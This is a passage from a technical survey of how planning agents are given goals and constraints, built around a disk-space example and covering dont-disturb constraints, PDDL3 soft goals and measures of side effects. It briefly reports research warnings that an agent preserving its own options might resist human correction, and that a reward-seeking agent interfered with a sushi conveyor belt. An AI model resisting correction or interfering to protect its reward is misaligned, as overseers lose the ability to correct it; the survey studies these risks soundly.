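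The other part of the reply is to show the user the plan before the agent carries it out. With a preview, as with a question about a particular fact, she only has to recognise what she wants. The preview needs to list only what changes, so plan A's would take two lines, one for the space gained and one for the report lost, even in a model with 1,000 facts. If the user rejects A and then D, adding one fact to her goal each time, she reaches plan C at the third preview and has completed her goal without reading the vocabulary.

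This works as long as she notices the line that matters, and studies of real users would need to test whether people do. A long plan can change hundreds of facts, which makes the preview another list to read. Unsaved work in the application would not appear in any preview, because the model has no fact for it. Somebody also has to be there to read the preview. An agent that frees disk space every night at three o'clock can rely only on the goal and the background list.

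## The case for a richer goal language

An agent that frees disk space overnight needs to be told more than which facts should be true in the morning. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a software agent makes room by deleting irreplaceable files. They kept the classical planner and its ordinary goals but added two kinds of instruction. Users could mark conditions the agent must never violate with dont-disturb, and use restore for those it may change temporarily if it reverses the changes before it finishes.

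### Safe plans and tidy plans

A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. Write s₀ for the initial state and s₁ to sₙ for the states after each of a plan's n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if

> for every j from 1 to n: if C is true in s₀, then C is true in sⱼ.

The condition can combine several facts. In the disk example, dont-disturb(report-present or report-copied) rules out plan A, because neither fact is true once the agent has deleted the report. Plan B passes because the copy exists before the original disappears, and plans C and D pass because they never touch the report. A constraint on report-present alone would rule out plan B as well.

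The "if" in the definition means that the agent protects only what was true when it started. If a rule says that a user's files must stay private and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other. For example, app-running and app-stopped cannot both be true throughout, but dont-disturb constraints on both facts only require the application to keep running, because app-stopped is false at the start and its constraint has no effect.

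A restore constraint looks only at the final state:

> if C is true in s₀, then C is true in sₙ, unless the goal requires C to be false.

With restore(app-running), the agent may stop the application as long as it starts it again. Plan D fails this test and plan C passes.

Weld and Etzioni strictly rank dont-disturb constraints above the user's request, and the request above restore constraints. The agent therefore refuses to free space if it would have to delete valuable files, but it will leave a compressed file uncompressed if that is the only way to do the job.

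The ranking settles conflicts in advance, though not always as the user would like. Suppose the user who must destroy personal data asks the agent to delete the report while dont-disturb(report-present or report-copied) is in force. The agent can satisfy both by copying the report before deleting it, but the personal data then survives in the copy.

### How the planner gets from A to B

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve subgoals. Before it adds one, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. In the disk example, delete-report makes report-present false, which breaks the constraint if report-copied is false too. The planner then has four possible repairs:

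- Disavow: if the result of the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner adds it.
- Confront: in richer action languages, some effects happen only under a condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false. If clear-cache deleted the report only when the report was inside the cache folder, the planner would move it out first.
- Evade: the planner accepts the effect but makes another part of the constraint true, so that the constraint as a whole still holds.
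- Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

The planner can't disavow the effect of delete-report, because the report exists at the start, and it can't confront the effect, because the deletion is unconditional. Evading the effect requires report-copied to be true after the deletion. Delete-report doesn't change that fact, so the planner has to make it true beforehand with copy-report, which gives plan B. The constraint leads the planner to consider this plan, which ordinary backward search never found.

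If the planner rejects this option, it uses clear-cache instead and produces plan D. Both plans have two actions, so a planner that minimises length could return either.

The planner handles restore constraints only after it has a safe plan. It then checks the plan's actions and adds a cleanup goal for each protected condition they have disturbed. For plan D with restore(app-running), the cleanup goal is app-running and the planner achieves it with start-app, which gives plan C. When the planner can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

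The safety test is fast, since its running time grows with the number of effects times the size of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni found the effect on total search time harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe one, or may never stop.

### What the authors doubted

Weld and Etzioni pointed out that their two-phase method can miss a tidy plan. Suppose the user adds restore(cache-present) and the planner chooses D in the first phase. No action recreates the cache, so the planner gives up on that cleanup goal, even though plan B would have left the cache alone. The planner could reconsider its first choice, but that might lead to an exhaustive search. The problem hadn't arisen in the cases they investigated, and they thought this was because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. That is less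 reassuring for the disk example, where neither way of freeing space is reversible.

They didn't claim that the two constraints were the right way to represent harm. Some goals legitimately use things up (making an omelette uses eggs), and neither constraint can require an agent to use as little as possible. They proposed a third kind, min-consume, but recognized that the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that consumes least. They also had no efficient way to weigh a small harm against a large benefit. They thought the most important open question was how to drop the assumptions that the agent knows everything relevant and that nothing else changes the world.

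### Forbidden states

Later research on conditions to avoid focused mainly on formulas in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events in a plan. Steinmetz and colleagues studied a simpler special case, the avoid condition, which must be false in every state of the plan. "Neither report-present nor report-copied" is an avoid condition that rules out plan A, just as the dont-disturb constraint does. The two differ if the report is already missing when the agent starts and no copy exists. The dont-disturb constraint then has nothing to protect, but the avoid condition is already true, so every plan is invalid, including the empty one.

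A planner can handle an avoid condition by discarding each state in which the condition is true. Steinmetz and colleagues compared this with three ways of translating the condition into an ordinary planning problem, and with more elaborate methods that predict when the planner can no longer avoid a forbidden state. They used 573 solvable tasks. Some were standard benchmarks from which they had separated the forbidden condition by hand, and some were transport problems in which they banned combinations of roads. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. When any valid plan was acceptable, the translations solved 43, 93 and 152 tasks, discarding states solved 271, and the best prediction methods solved 279.

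Prediction helped much more on 290 tasks that the avoid condition made impossible. Discarding states proved 83 of them impossible, and the best predictor proved 139. In the disk example, no plan can free any space if the user forbids the loss of either the report or the cache. A planner that only discards states still has to visit all four states reachable by copying the report and switching the application on and off. In a large problem, it could run out of time before showing that the user's conditions rule out every plan.

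Users who add conditions will run into such conflicts, so an agent should be able to explain them. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses two definitions for this. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that the agent can't achieve together, though it could achieve the rest if the user dropped any one of them. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, where removing only some of the set would not be enough. In the disk example, {space-free, report-present, cache-present} is a minimal unsolvable subset, and each of its three facts alone is a minimal correction set. The agent can therefore tell the user that she has to give up the free space, the report or the cache, and she can decide which matters least to her.

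### Conditions on the course of a plan

PDDL3 added conditions of this kind to the standard planning language. Gerevini and Long designed it for the fifth International Planning Competition (IPC-5) and described it in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (2005). The competition's website lists soft goals and state trajectory constraints as the main new features. A state trajectory constraint is a condition on the whole sequence of states from s₀ to sₙ, so the goal test no longer applies only to the last state. The table applies some of the operators to the disk example.

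| Condition | Meaning | Plans it permits |
|---|---|---|
| `(always (report-present))` | the report exists in every state | C, D |
| `(always (or (report-present) (report-copied)))` | the report or a copy exists in every state | B, C, D |
| `(always (app-running))` | the application never stops | A, B |
| `(sometime (report-copied))` | a copy exists in at least one state | B |
| `(sometime-after (app-stopped) (app-running))` | whenever the application is off, it runs again later | A, B, C |

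Combining the second and fifth conditions lets the planner choose between B and C. Other operators set deadlines, limit how often something may happen, or require one thing to happen before another. Authors can also put constraints in the domain file, as in UCPOP. Gerevini and Long intended this for safety conditions, legal limits and operating procedures.

Few people seem to use these features. Planning.wiki, a community reference for PDDL, rates planner support for constraints as "Medium" and their usage as "Low". One technical obstacle has been grounding, or writing out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it might apply to. The best existing translator of PDDL3 constraints, TCORE, needs the grounded problem. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two translators that don't. On 280 new problems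 based on the latest planning competition, their translations had seven or eight actions on average, while TCORE's had about 21,000. But the same planner solved a similar number of problems with all three, 246 and 238 with the new translations and 245 with TCORE's. On an older benchmark with hundreds of constraints per problem, TCORE still did best.

*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) extends such translations to robots that must plan their movements as well as their actions. Translation time grew by roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds for each added constraint. At that rate, translation will stay fast for as many constraints as a user is likely to think of.

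### Putting a price on the report

A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy. Often the user would prefer a condition to hold but would accept a plan that violates it. For these cases PDDL3 has soft goals, which the planner may leave unmet at a stated penalty. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes how they work. The user labels a condition as a preference and names it. Violating the preference never makes a plan invalid, but the expression `is-violated` counts the violations, and the user multiplies this count by a weight in the formula that the planner minimises.

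For the disk example, suppose that each action costs 1, losing the cache costs 5 and losing the report costs 20:

```
(:goal (and (space-free)
            (preference keep-report (report-present))
            (preference keep-cache (cache-present))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost)
                     (* 20 (is-violated keep-report))
                     (* 5 (is-violated keep-cache))))
```

The user might instead accept a copy and write the first preference as `(or (report-present) (report-copied))`. The last two columns of the table give each plan's total cost under the two versions of this preference.

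| Plan | Actions | Cache penalty | Total if only the original counts | Total if a copy also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

In the first version, the planner chooses D and the application stays off. It found plan C, which restarts the application, but rejected it because start-app costs 1 and the user had set no penalty for a stopped application. Omitting a penalty sets it to zero, which has the same effect as leaving the fact out of a plain goal. If the user set a penalty of 2 for a stopped application, D would cost 9 and the planner would choose C at 8, but she would have to think of the application first.

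In the second version, B wins easily and the agent deletes the original. That suits a user who only needs the contents. But if her colleagues open the report through a link to the original file, the link breaks, and the model has no fact she could have used to specify that it must keep working.

The richer language lets her rank plans that are equal under a plain goal. She can say that a backup is good enough and how much less the cache matters than the report. But the language doesn't help her notice that she has left out the application.

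### Turning soft goals into ordinary costs

Planners don't need special machinery for such prices. Keyder and Geffner start from the usual definition, in which the utility of a plan π is the value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

> u(π) = (sum of u(p) over the soft goals p that π achieves) − c(π).

They then translate the problem into one with only ordinary goals and action costs. For each soft goal p, the new problem has a compulsory goal p′, which the planner can achieve in two ways. The action collect(p) has zero cost but requires p to be true. The action forgo(p) requires p to be false and has cost u(p). An extra action called end separates the real plan from the collect and forgo actions, so that the planner can't collect a soft goal p and then make p false.

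Under the first version of the prices, plan D becomes stop-app, clear-cache, end, collect(report-present), forgo(cache-present). Its cost is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 5 = 7, as in the table. In general, if π′ is the translated form of π,

> c(π′) = (sum of u(p) over all soft goals) − u(π).

The sum is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost translated plan always has the highest utility. In the disk example, the sum is 25 and the utility of D is 20 − 2 = 18, so the cost is again 25 − 18 = 7.

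For alternatives like "report-present or report-copied", the translation also adds a new fact for the whole condition and a free action for each alternative, one requiring the report and the other requiring the copy. Either action makes the new fact true, and the planner can then collect it. The translation treats a penalty for a bad condition as a reward for avoiding it. Percassi and Gerevini later extended the approach to the full set of qualitative preferences in PDDL3, including those about what happens during a plan.

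The translation also did well in practice. Keyder and Geffner took 180 problems from the soft-goal track of the 2008 competition, where planners had to find the best possible plan. The track's winner had solved 71 of them in their original form, and an ordinary cost-minimising planner solved 78 in translated form. In a second test, with 90 of the same problems and 20 from an earlier competition, planners only had to find as good a plan as they could. The ordinary planner LAMA produced the best plan for 97 of these 110, and the most successful soft-goal planner did so for 34.

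Not every planner benefited. Mips-XXL, for example, solved 55 of the 180 problems in its soft-goal version and 50 in its ordinary one. Benton, Do and Kambhampati had also obtained better results with a soft-goal planner than with an earlier form of the translation in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*. Keyder and Geffner attributed this mainly to a search heuristic that led the other team's cost-based planner to give up every soft goal.

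*Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) applies related devices to a practical problem, planning the order in which to update a system's configuration. It treats safety conditions as hard constraints and a wish to apply one update before another as a preference. If a plan breaks the preferred order, the planner must add an action that incurs the penalty before it can extend the plan further.

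### Why not a full utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to every state, and the planner looks for the best outcome it can reach. Weld and Etzioni considered this approach but chose a weaker language so that their planner could stop at the first plan that achieves the goal and respects the constraints. An agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan in the worst case.

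A complete utility function would, in principle, address the problem of forgetting. To assign a number to each of the 64 states in the disk example, the user would have to consider states with the application off and decide how much she minded them. But 1,000 facts give 2^1000 states, so nobody could write out a complete function. Any shorter form, such as a weight per fact, requires the user to choose which facts to weight, and she could forget one again. Even a complete function would cover only the facts in the vocabulary, which don't include her unsaved work.

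Shorter forms can also misstate what the user wants. Suppose she values the report at 20 and a copy at 20 as separate soft goals. The lowest-cost plan is now to copy the report, stop the application and clear the cache, at a cost of 8. Plan D keeps the original safe but costs 27 because the missing copy counts as a loss, so the planner makes a copy that nobody needs.

Prices also allow trades that the user might reject, as when the planner in the earlier scoring example gave up a report worth 1.5 points to save two actions. A hard constraint would rule that out at any cost, though it would also make the agent refuse when the user would gladly have made the trade. Gerevini and Long admit that it can be hard to find weights that express an absolute priority, because the penalty has to exceed any cost that a plan could run up, and the author may not know how high that is. They offer a formula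 for one such case, in which a constraint called C should always matter more than the duration of the plan:

> minimise is-violated(C) + (1 − 1/total-time).

The second term stays below 1 for any plan that lasts at least one unit of time, so a plan that respects the constraint always beats one that breaks it. Most users would need an expert to come up with this formula.

The position of a quantifier also matters. If the user writes a single preference, "all files survive", the planner incurs the same penalty for losing one file as for losing a hundred, so after the first loss, losing more files adds no penalty. If she writes "for each file, a preference that it survives", each lost file adds its own penalty.

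### Must and should

Recent work tries to spare users from choosing numbers. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps people plan things like holidays and weddings with a language model. Users write constraints in their own words and mark each one as hard or soft. The same researchers had earlier built a planning tool with a slider for the strictness of each constraint, but users found it hard to choose a value or tell what effect it had. Other work had found that a tool with only hard constraints was too rigid. In U-Define, a model checker, a program that tests a plan against logical rules, verifies the hard constraints, and a language model rates each plan against the soft ones with one to five stars. In studies with general users and experts, people found the system more useful and more satisfying with the two categories, and no harder to use.

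However, the hard constraints in U-Define are less strict than Weld and Etzioni's. The system checks them after a language model has written the plans, lists the plans with the fewest violations first, and lets the user decide. Because it never rejects a plan, it needs someone to read the results, as a plan preview does.

With two categories, someone or some program must also still put each wish in the right one. *ASTOR* (2026) turns written requests into optimisation problems with hard constraints and preferences (soft constraints). In 180 travel-planning tasks, it treated 17 of 124 preferences as hard and 5 of 116 hard constraints as preferences. Most of these errors were harmless. The paper concludes that methods usually get such problems wrong by making a preference too strict or combining preferences wrongly, and seldom by missing one. But these preferences were stated in the requests.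 Given the request "free some disk space", a perfect translator would produce {space-free} and no constraints.

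## The case for preserving what the goal does not mention

Someone who types "free some disk space" has stated no constraints, but a planner could still treat everything she didn't mention as something to leave alone. Klassen and colleagues propose this as a conservative default in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. An agent that can't tell which changes people would mind should choose a plan that reaches the goal and leaves the world as close as possible to how it was. This spares the user from having to foresee a danger and write a protection against it, as dont-disturb requires.

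To apply this default, we need a way to measure how much a plan disturbs the world. Klassen and colleagues first count the facts a plan changes, then consider what the plan prevents other people and machines from doing afterwards.

### Counting changed facts

They call a changed fact a fluent side effect, "fluent" being the planning term for a fact. It is a fact outside the goal whose truth value differs between the initial state and the final one. A valid plan π has this many:

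> |{f ∉ G : f is true in exactly one of I and result(π, I)}|.

A plan is fluent-preserving if no other valid plan has fewer. The disk example gives these counts:

| Plan | Facts changed, apart from space-free | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | report-present lost | 1 |
| B | report-present lost, report-copied gained | 2 |
| C | cache-present lost | 1 |
| D | cache-present and app-running lost, app-stopped gained | 3 |

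A planner that minimises the count will never return D when C is available, so it restarts the application without being told to. But A and C tie, because losing the only copy of a report counts the same as losing a cache. B has a higher count than A, although the only difference is that B makes a backup first. D's count depends partly on notation. Stopping the application changes two facts because STRIPS needs a positive fact for "not running". With app-running alone, D's count would be 2.

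Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Their general definition accepts any measure of distance between the two states, so whoever writes the planning problem could give the report more weight than the cache. But someone would have to choose those weights, which brings back the difficulties of deciding how much each fact matters.

The count also covers only facts in the vocabulary. Plan C may destroy unsaved work in the application, but this adds nothing to its count. A larger vocabulary learned from data might include that work, but it would probably also include many facts that nobody cares about, such as when a program last opened a file, and each of these would count as much as the report.

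### How a planner minimises the count

Ordinary planners can minimise the cost of a plan, so Klassen and colleagues turn side effects into costs. They adapt Keyder and Geffner's translation of soft goals, treating the initial value of every fact outside the goal as a soft goal with a penalty of 1. For the disk example, the translation works like this:

1. The five original actions cost nothing. They are possible only until the planner performs a new action, end.
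2. The action end requires space-free, so the planner has to reach the original goal first.
3. Each of the other five facts gets two new actions. Check(f) requires f to have its initial value and costs 0, while cross(f) requires f to have changed and costs 1. Either one adds a new fact, noted(f).
4. The new goal requires the planner to have performed end and noted all five facts.

Plan C becomes stop-app, clear-cache, start-app, end, check(report-present), check(report-copied), cross(cache-present), check(app-running), check(app-stopped). It costs 1.

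The translated problem has 12 facts and 16 actions, up from 6 and 5. The planner could note the five facts in 120 orders, all with the same result, so Klassen and colleagues fix one order to reduce the search. The translation is correct because, after end, only one of check(f) and cross(f) is possible for each fact, so a plan that notes each fact once has a cost equal to its number of side effects. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues give this proof and those for their other translations in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*.

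Because the original actions have zero cost, plan length no longer matters, and a planner could return either A or C in the disk example. If the author broke the tie in favour of shorter plans, the agent would delete the report.

### Later goals that a plan blocks

Klassen and colleagues distinguish bad changes from harmless ones by whom they affect. A robot that finishes its job still holding a screwdriver may be better off, but anyone else who needs the screwdriver is worse off. They also give the example of roommates who share a kitchen and cook separately, where whoever cooks first should leave the kitchen usable for the next. In their setup, the agent carries out its plan, and then someone, possibly the same agent, tries to achieve their own goal.

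A plan has a goal side effect if an agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but can't reach it from the plan's final state. To score a plan, the author supplies a list H of pairs, each containing a possible later goal g and an agent i who might pursue it, with a weight w for each pair:

> score(π) = sum of w(g, i) over the pairs in H for which i can no longer reach g after π.

A plan is goal-preserving if no other valid plan has a lower score.

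Suppose that the laptop's owner will act after the agent, with two actions available to her.

| Owner's action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| restore-report | report-copied | report-present | nothing |
| rebuild-cache | app-running | cache-present | space-free |

She might want {report-present} or {cache-present}, each with a weight of 1. After plan A she still has the cache, but no copy of the report to restore. After B she can restore the report. After C she has the report and can rebuild the cache, because the application is running. After D she has the report but can't rebuild the cache, because the application is off and neither of her actions starts it. Plans A and D therefore score 1, because each leaves one goal out of reach, and B and C score 0.

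The planner will now choose B or C. Ordinary backward search never found either plan, because their extra steps help only with what the owner can do next.

The scores depend on which actions the model gives the owner. If she could also start the application, D would score 0. The scores also depend on the weights. Klassen and colleagues suggest setting each weight to the probability that its agent will pursue its goal next, which makes the score the probability that the next goal pursued is blocked. If the owner will want the report with probability 0.9 and the cache with probability 0.1, A scores 0.9 and D scores 0.1. An author could also give weight to goals that nobody is likely to choose, to leave people free to choose them.

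The score covers only one later goal at a time. When the owner rebuilds the cache after plan C, she uses up the space the agent just freed, and the score doesn't include this effect. Klassen and colleagues call their approach "somewhat myopic" because it leaves out sequences of later goals.

### Plans that somebody is already following

After plan B the owner can get her report back, but only if she knows to restore it. If she just opens the folder, the report isn't there. Klassen and colleagues cover such cases with the concept of a policy side effect. A policy gives an agent's next action in each state, and a partial policy does so for only some states. A plan has a policy side effect if an agent following its policy would have reached its goal from the initial state but no longer does so after the plan.

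Suppose the owner gets the report by opening the folder, which changes nothing in the model, and gets the cache by performing rebuild-cache whenever the cache is missing. The table adds these two policies to the earlier measures.

| Plan | Facts changed | Later goals blocked | Policies broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only plan C leaves both of the owner's habits working. A plan that blocks a goal also breaks every policy for reaching it, since no policy can reach an unreachable goal. But a plan can break a policy without blocking the goal, as plan B does. The extra precision requires the author to know how other people pursue their goals as well as what those goals are.

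### Checking somebody else's goals

The translations for policies and goals also use check and cross actions, with the weights as costs. For a policy, the program works backwards through the other agent's plan to find what must be true for the plan's last few actions to succeed. The owner's cache policy succeeds if cache-present is true, in which case she does nothing, or if app-running is true, in which case she performs rebuild-cache. If either condition holds in the final state, the planner can check the policy at no cost.

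Goals require more work because the planner has to find a plan for reaching them. When the agent has finished, an action called clone stores a copy of the final state. The planner then looks for a way to reach the owner's first goal using her actions, and a reset action brings back the stored state before the planner tries the next goal. Plan B becomes copy-report, delete-report, clone, reset, restore-report, check(report-present), reset, check(cache-present), with a cost of 0. With plan A, none of the owner's actions can recover the report, so the planner has to use cross(report-present), which adds to the plan's cost.

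This makes the score optimistic, because it counts a goal as open if any sequence of the owner's actions reaches it, even a long one she would never think of.

### The wildlife problem and the other tests

Klassen and colleagues tested the three translations on four domains, one of which they designed. In this domain, called the Canadian wildlife domain, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals.

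The truck can clean up to three cells on the way. In the paper's illustration, it cleans cells that let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, so only the wood is out of reach. But the raccoon has to find a new path, so the plan blocks one goal and breaks two policies.

The other domains came from planning competitions. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers; in storage, hoists move crates; and in floortile, robots paint tiles that no robot can stand on afterwards. Klassen and colleagues turned each aircraft, hoist and robot into a separate agent. They picked these domains because the agents can seriously interfere with each other. The tests therefore show what the methods can prevent, but they don't measure how often ordinary plans cause such interference.

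In six of the ten distinct problems, the ordinary plan blocked no goals, and neither did any of the alternatives that were scored for blocked goals. The table shows the other four.

| Problem | Later goals | Blocked by ordinary plan | Blocked by fluent-preserving plan | Blocked by goal-preserving plan | Ordinary planning time | Goal-preserving planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s | 38.0 s |
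| floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 s | 56.4 s |
| floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 s | 97.2 s |
| storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s | 16.2 s |

Minimising changed facts gave mixed results. In the wildlife problem it cut the number of changed facts from 17 to 13, but the truck still blocked all three goals. In floortile-a it cut the number from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. In the last two problems it prevented all the damage. Klassen and colleagues say that its modest benefits may be anecdotal.

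Measuring the damage directly worked better. Of the 52 policies to preserve across the ten problems, ordinary plans broke 40, fluent-preserving plans broke 33, and policy-preserving plans broke 11.

All three methods were at least ten times slower than ordinary planning, which never took more than half a second. Across the ten problems, planning took 6 to 20 seconds with the fluent translation, 5 to 10 with the policy translation and 14 to 97 with the goal translation. Klassen and colleagues used LM-Cut, a configuration of the Fast Downward planner, for everything except the goal translation, whose conditional effects required LAMA, another configuration. Some of the difference in speed may come from this switch.

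These problems were small, and the methods slowed down quickly as problems grew. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the objects in storage-c by adding irrelevant duplicates, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but preparing each translation took about 50 seconds instead of 0.9. Planning time rose from 7 seconds to 163.5 with the fluent translation, and from 16.2 to 53.7 with the goal translation. This is a problem for a method that needs a large vocabulary to detect damage. Klassen and colleagues attributed part of the slowdown to their program, which writes out every action for every combination of objects before translating anything.

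### Who writes the list of later goals

Somebody has to supply H, and a user who forgot the report when stating her goal could just as easily leave it out of H. If H contains only {cache-present}, plan A scores 0 and the agent may delete the report.

Klassen and colleagues mention that H could include every possible goal. In the disk example, the owner can reach seven goals from the initial state, one for each non-empty combination of report-present, cache-present and app-running. Plan A blocks four of them, B and C block none, and D blocks six. The planner still picks B or C, the considerate plans, without anyone having to think of the report. But if B and C were unavailable, it would delete the report (A) rather than leave the application off (D), because D blocks more goals. Including every goal removes the need to choose which ones to list, but weighting them equally can still rank the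 plans badly.

Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot working to protect a list of goals might disrupt the environment further and block goals missing from the list. Someone could also reverse the method to make a plan that deliberately limits what other people can do.

Some recent planning work counts only what specialists have marked as bad. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) assumes that domain experts and ethics specialists set a penalty for each violation, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) gives a PDDL problem a counter for the dangers a plan has triggered. With either method, the backup in plan B would count against the plan only if somebody had marked copying as harmful. The drawback is that an unlisted danger would not count against a plan either, whereas a plain count of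 changed facts would at least include it.

### Changes that somebody wants

A conservative agent also resists changes that the user would welcome. If {report-present} is on the list of later goals, a user who must destroy personal data has the same problem as with dont-disturb, because the agent copies the report before deleting it. With this default, the user has to name the changes she wants in addition to her goal. An agent could reduce that work by asking her which changes are acceptable.

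*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) raised the more general worry that an agent penalised for every difference from the initial state would resist changes from any source, including nature and other agents. Klassen and colleagues reply that this matters little in classical planning, which assumes that only the agent's actions change anything. That reply defends the definition, but the assumption rarely holds on a laptop that someone is using.

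Reinforcement learning researchers had already encountered the problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave an agent extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks. They treated every state of the environment as the goal of one possible task, all equally likely, so nobody had to list the tasks by hand. If the agent could complete a task in n steps, it earned γⁿ for that task, where γ is a number slightly below 1.

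One of their test environments was a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. When a dish reaches the end of the belt, a person eats it, and every task involving the dish becomes impossible. The agent therefore took the dish off the belt to protect its reward.

Their remedy was to compare the agent's situation with what would have happened by default, for instance if it had done nothing. Let n′ be the number of steps needed to complete the task from that default situation. The reward for the task becomes

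> min(γⁿ, γⁿ′).

If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the task is impossible in the default situation and γⁿ′ is 0. The agent gets no reward for saving the dish, so it leaves the dish on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere whenever actions have predictable results.

They also compared their method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. That reward protected a vase when the agent could walk around it. It failed when the task required an irreversible step, because the agent lost the reward whatever it did and so had no reason to avoid other side effects. The same would happen in the disk example, where the agent can't undo either way of freeing space. The future-task method prevented every side effect in the environments small enough for an exact calculation. In the largest environment, an approximate version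 caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

The method needs someone to define the default, and the definition affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the agent compares each step with doing nothing from that moment on, then once the door is open, the default already includes the vase falling, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare with doing nothing from the beginning, when the door was still shut.

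### Other people acting at the same time

Klassen and colleagues assume that the other agents wait until the first agent has finished, and they list this assumption among the limits of their work. But a laptop's owner doesn't wait for a plan to finish before using the laptop. According to the table, Plan C breaks none of her policies, yet it turns the application off for two steps, when she may be typing in it. None of the three measures can detect this, because they depend only on the final state.

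*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed side effects among several agents as an open problem. It noted that cooperation would be useful because one agent may be able to reverse another's side effects. To plan for that, an agent would have to know how every other agent's actions affect the rest.

### Keeping options open for whom?

The reinforcement-learning methods mostly preserve what the agent itself can do. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can still reach something it puts on a high shelf, but shorter agents can't. In their companion work, *Be Considerate* (2021), a reinforcement-learning agent considers other agents' future welfare and ability to act, and its designer can set how much those agents matter relative to the agent itself.

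Attainable utility preservation is one of the methods that look at the agent's own abilities. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract a penalty from the reward R for taking action a in state s:

> R(s, a) − λ · average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Each Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to collect if it had a different objective i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that makes other objectives much easier or much harder therefore gets a large penalty.

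They tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which an agent builds or removes patterns of living cells near green patterns that its reward ignores. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, an agent with just one additional objective, learned from random exploration, caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 111% as much reward. In another task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects.

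The same experiments included an agent penalized for cells that differed from their initial state, which is close to counting changed facts. In the three tasks where the world stayed still, it avoided side effects well, and in two of them better than attainable utility preservation, though it earned less reward. In the task with new cells, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. Counting changes seems to work best when only the agent changes the world, as classical planning assumes.

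If λ is too high, the agent stops moving. A planner that follows the conservative default can't fail this way, because it compares only plans that reach the goal. But it will delete the report if that is the only way to free space, whereas a dont-disturb constraint would rule out that plan.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason why keeping options open is sensible when an objective may be incomplete. They assume that a person will reveal the true objective at some later time, and that until then the agent knows only how likely each candidate is. If the person reveals it with probability p at each step, the agent does best by maximising, over time, a reward that for each state equals

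> (1 − p) · (average reward of the state) + p · (average of the best total reward obtainable from the state).

Both terms are averages over the candidate objectives. The first rewards doing what the agent is probably supposed to do, and the second rewards being ready for a correction. The second term counts more when a correction is more likely.

They also warn about the second term, because an agent that protects its own ability to pursue objectives might prevent people from correcting it. A score for what other people can still do, like the one Klassen and colleagues use, gives the agent less reason to resist correction if those people's goals include being able to correct it.

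### From planners to language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies related ideas to agents built on language models. Its method keeps the general form of the attainable-utility penalty but lets any scoring system supply the numbers. It also adjusts the penalty's strength during use to hold the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

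*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for the result and a separate penalty for harmful steps. Its rules include checking a precondition before acting and reading something before changing it. On small system-administration and customer-service tasks, almost all runs broke no rules and the success rate stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, though the small model tested rarely succeeded with or without it. The rules apply across many tasks, so a user doesn't have to repeat them, but somebody still had to write them. They are closer to a background list of safety constraints than to a default of leaving everything alone.

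Current agents don't seem to adopt such a default reliably on their own. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on task descriptions that omitted a piece of information or stated it ambiguously. When that information was a constraint, agents' task completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their compliance was 73 points lower. A preference for changing little could recover some of that loss where the missing constraint protects something that already exists, but it could not reveal a spending limit or a deadline that the user never mentioned.

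## The case for inferring the intended goal and asking

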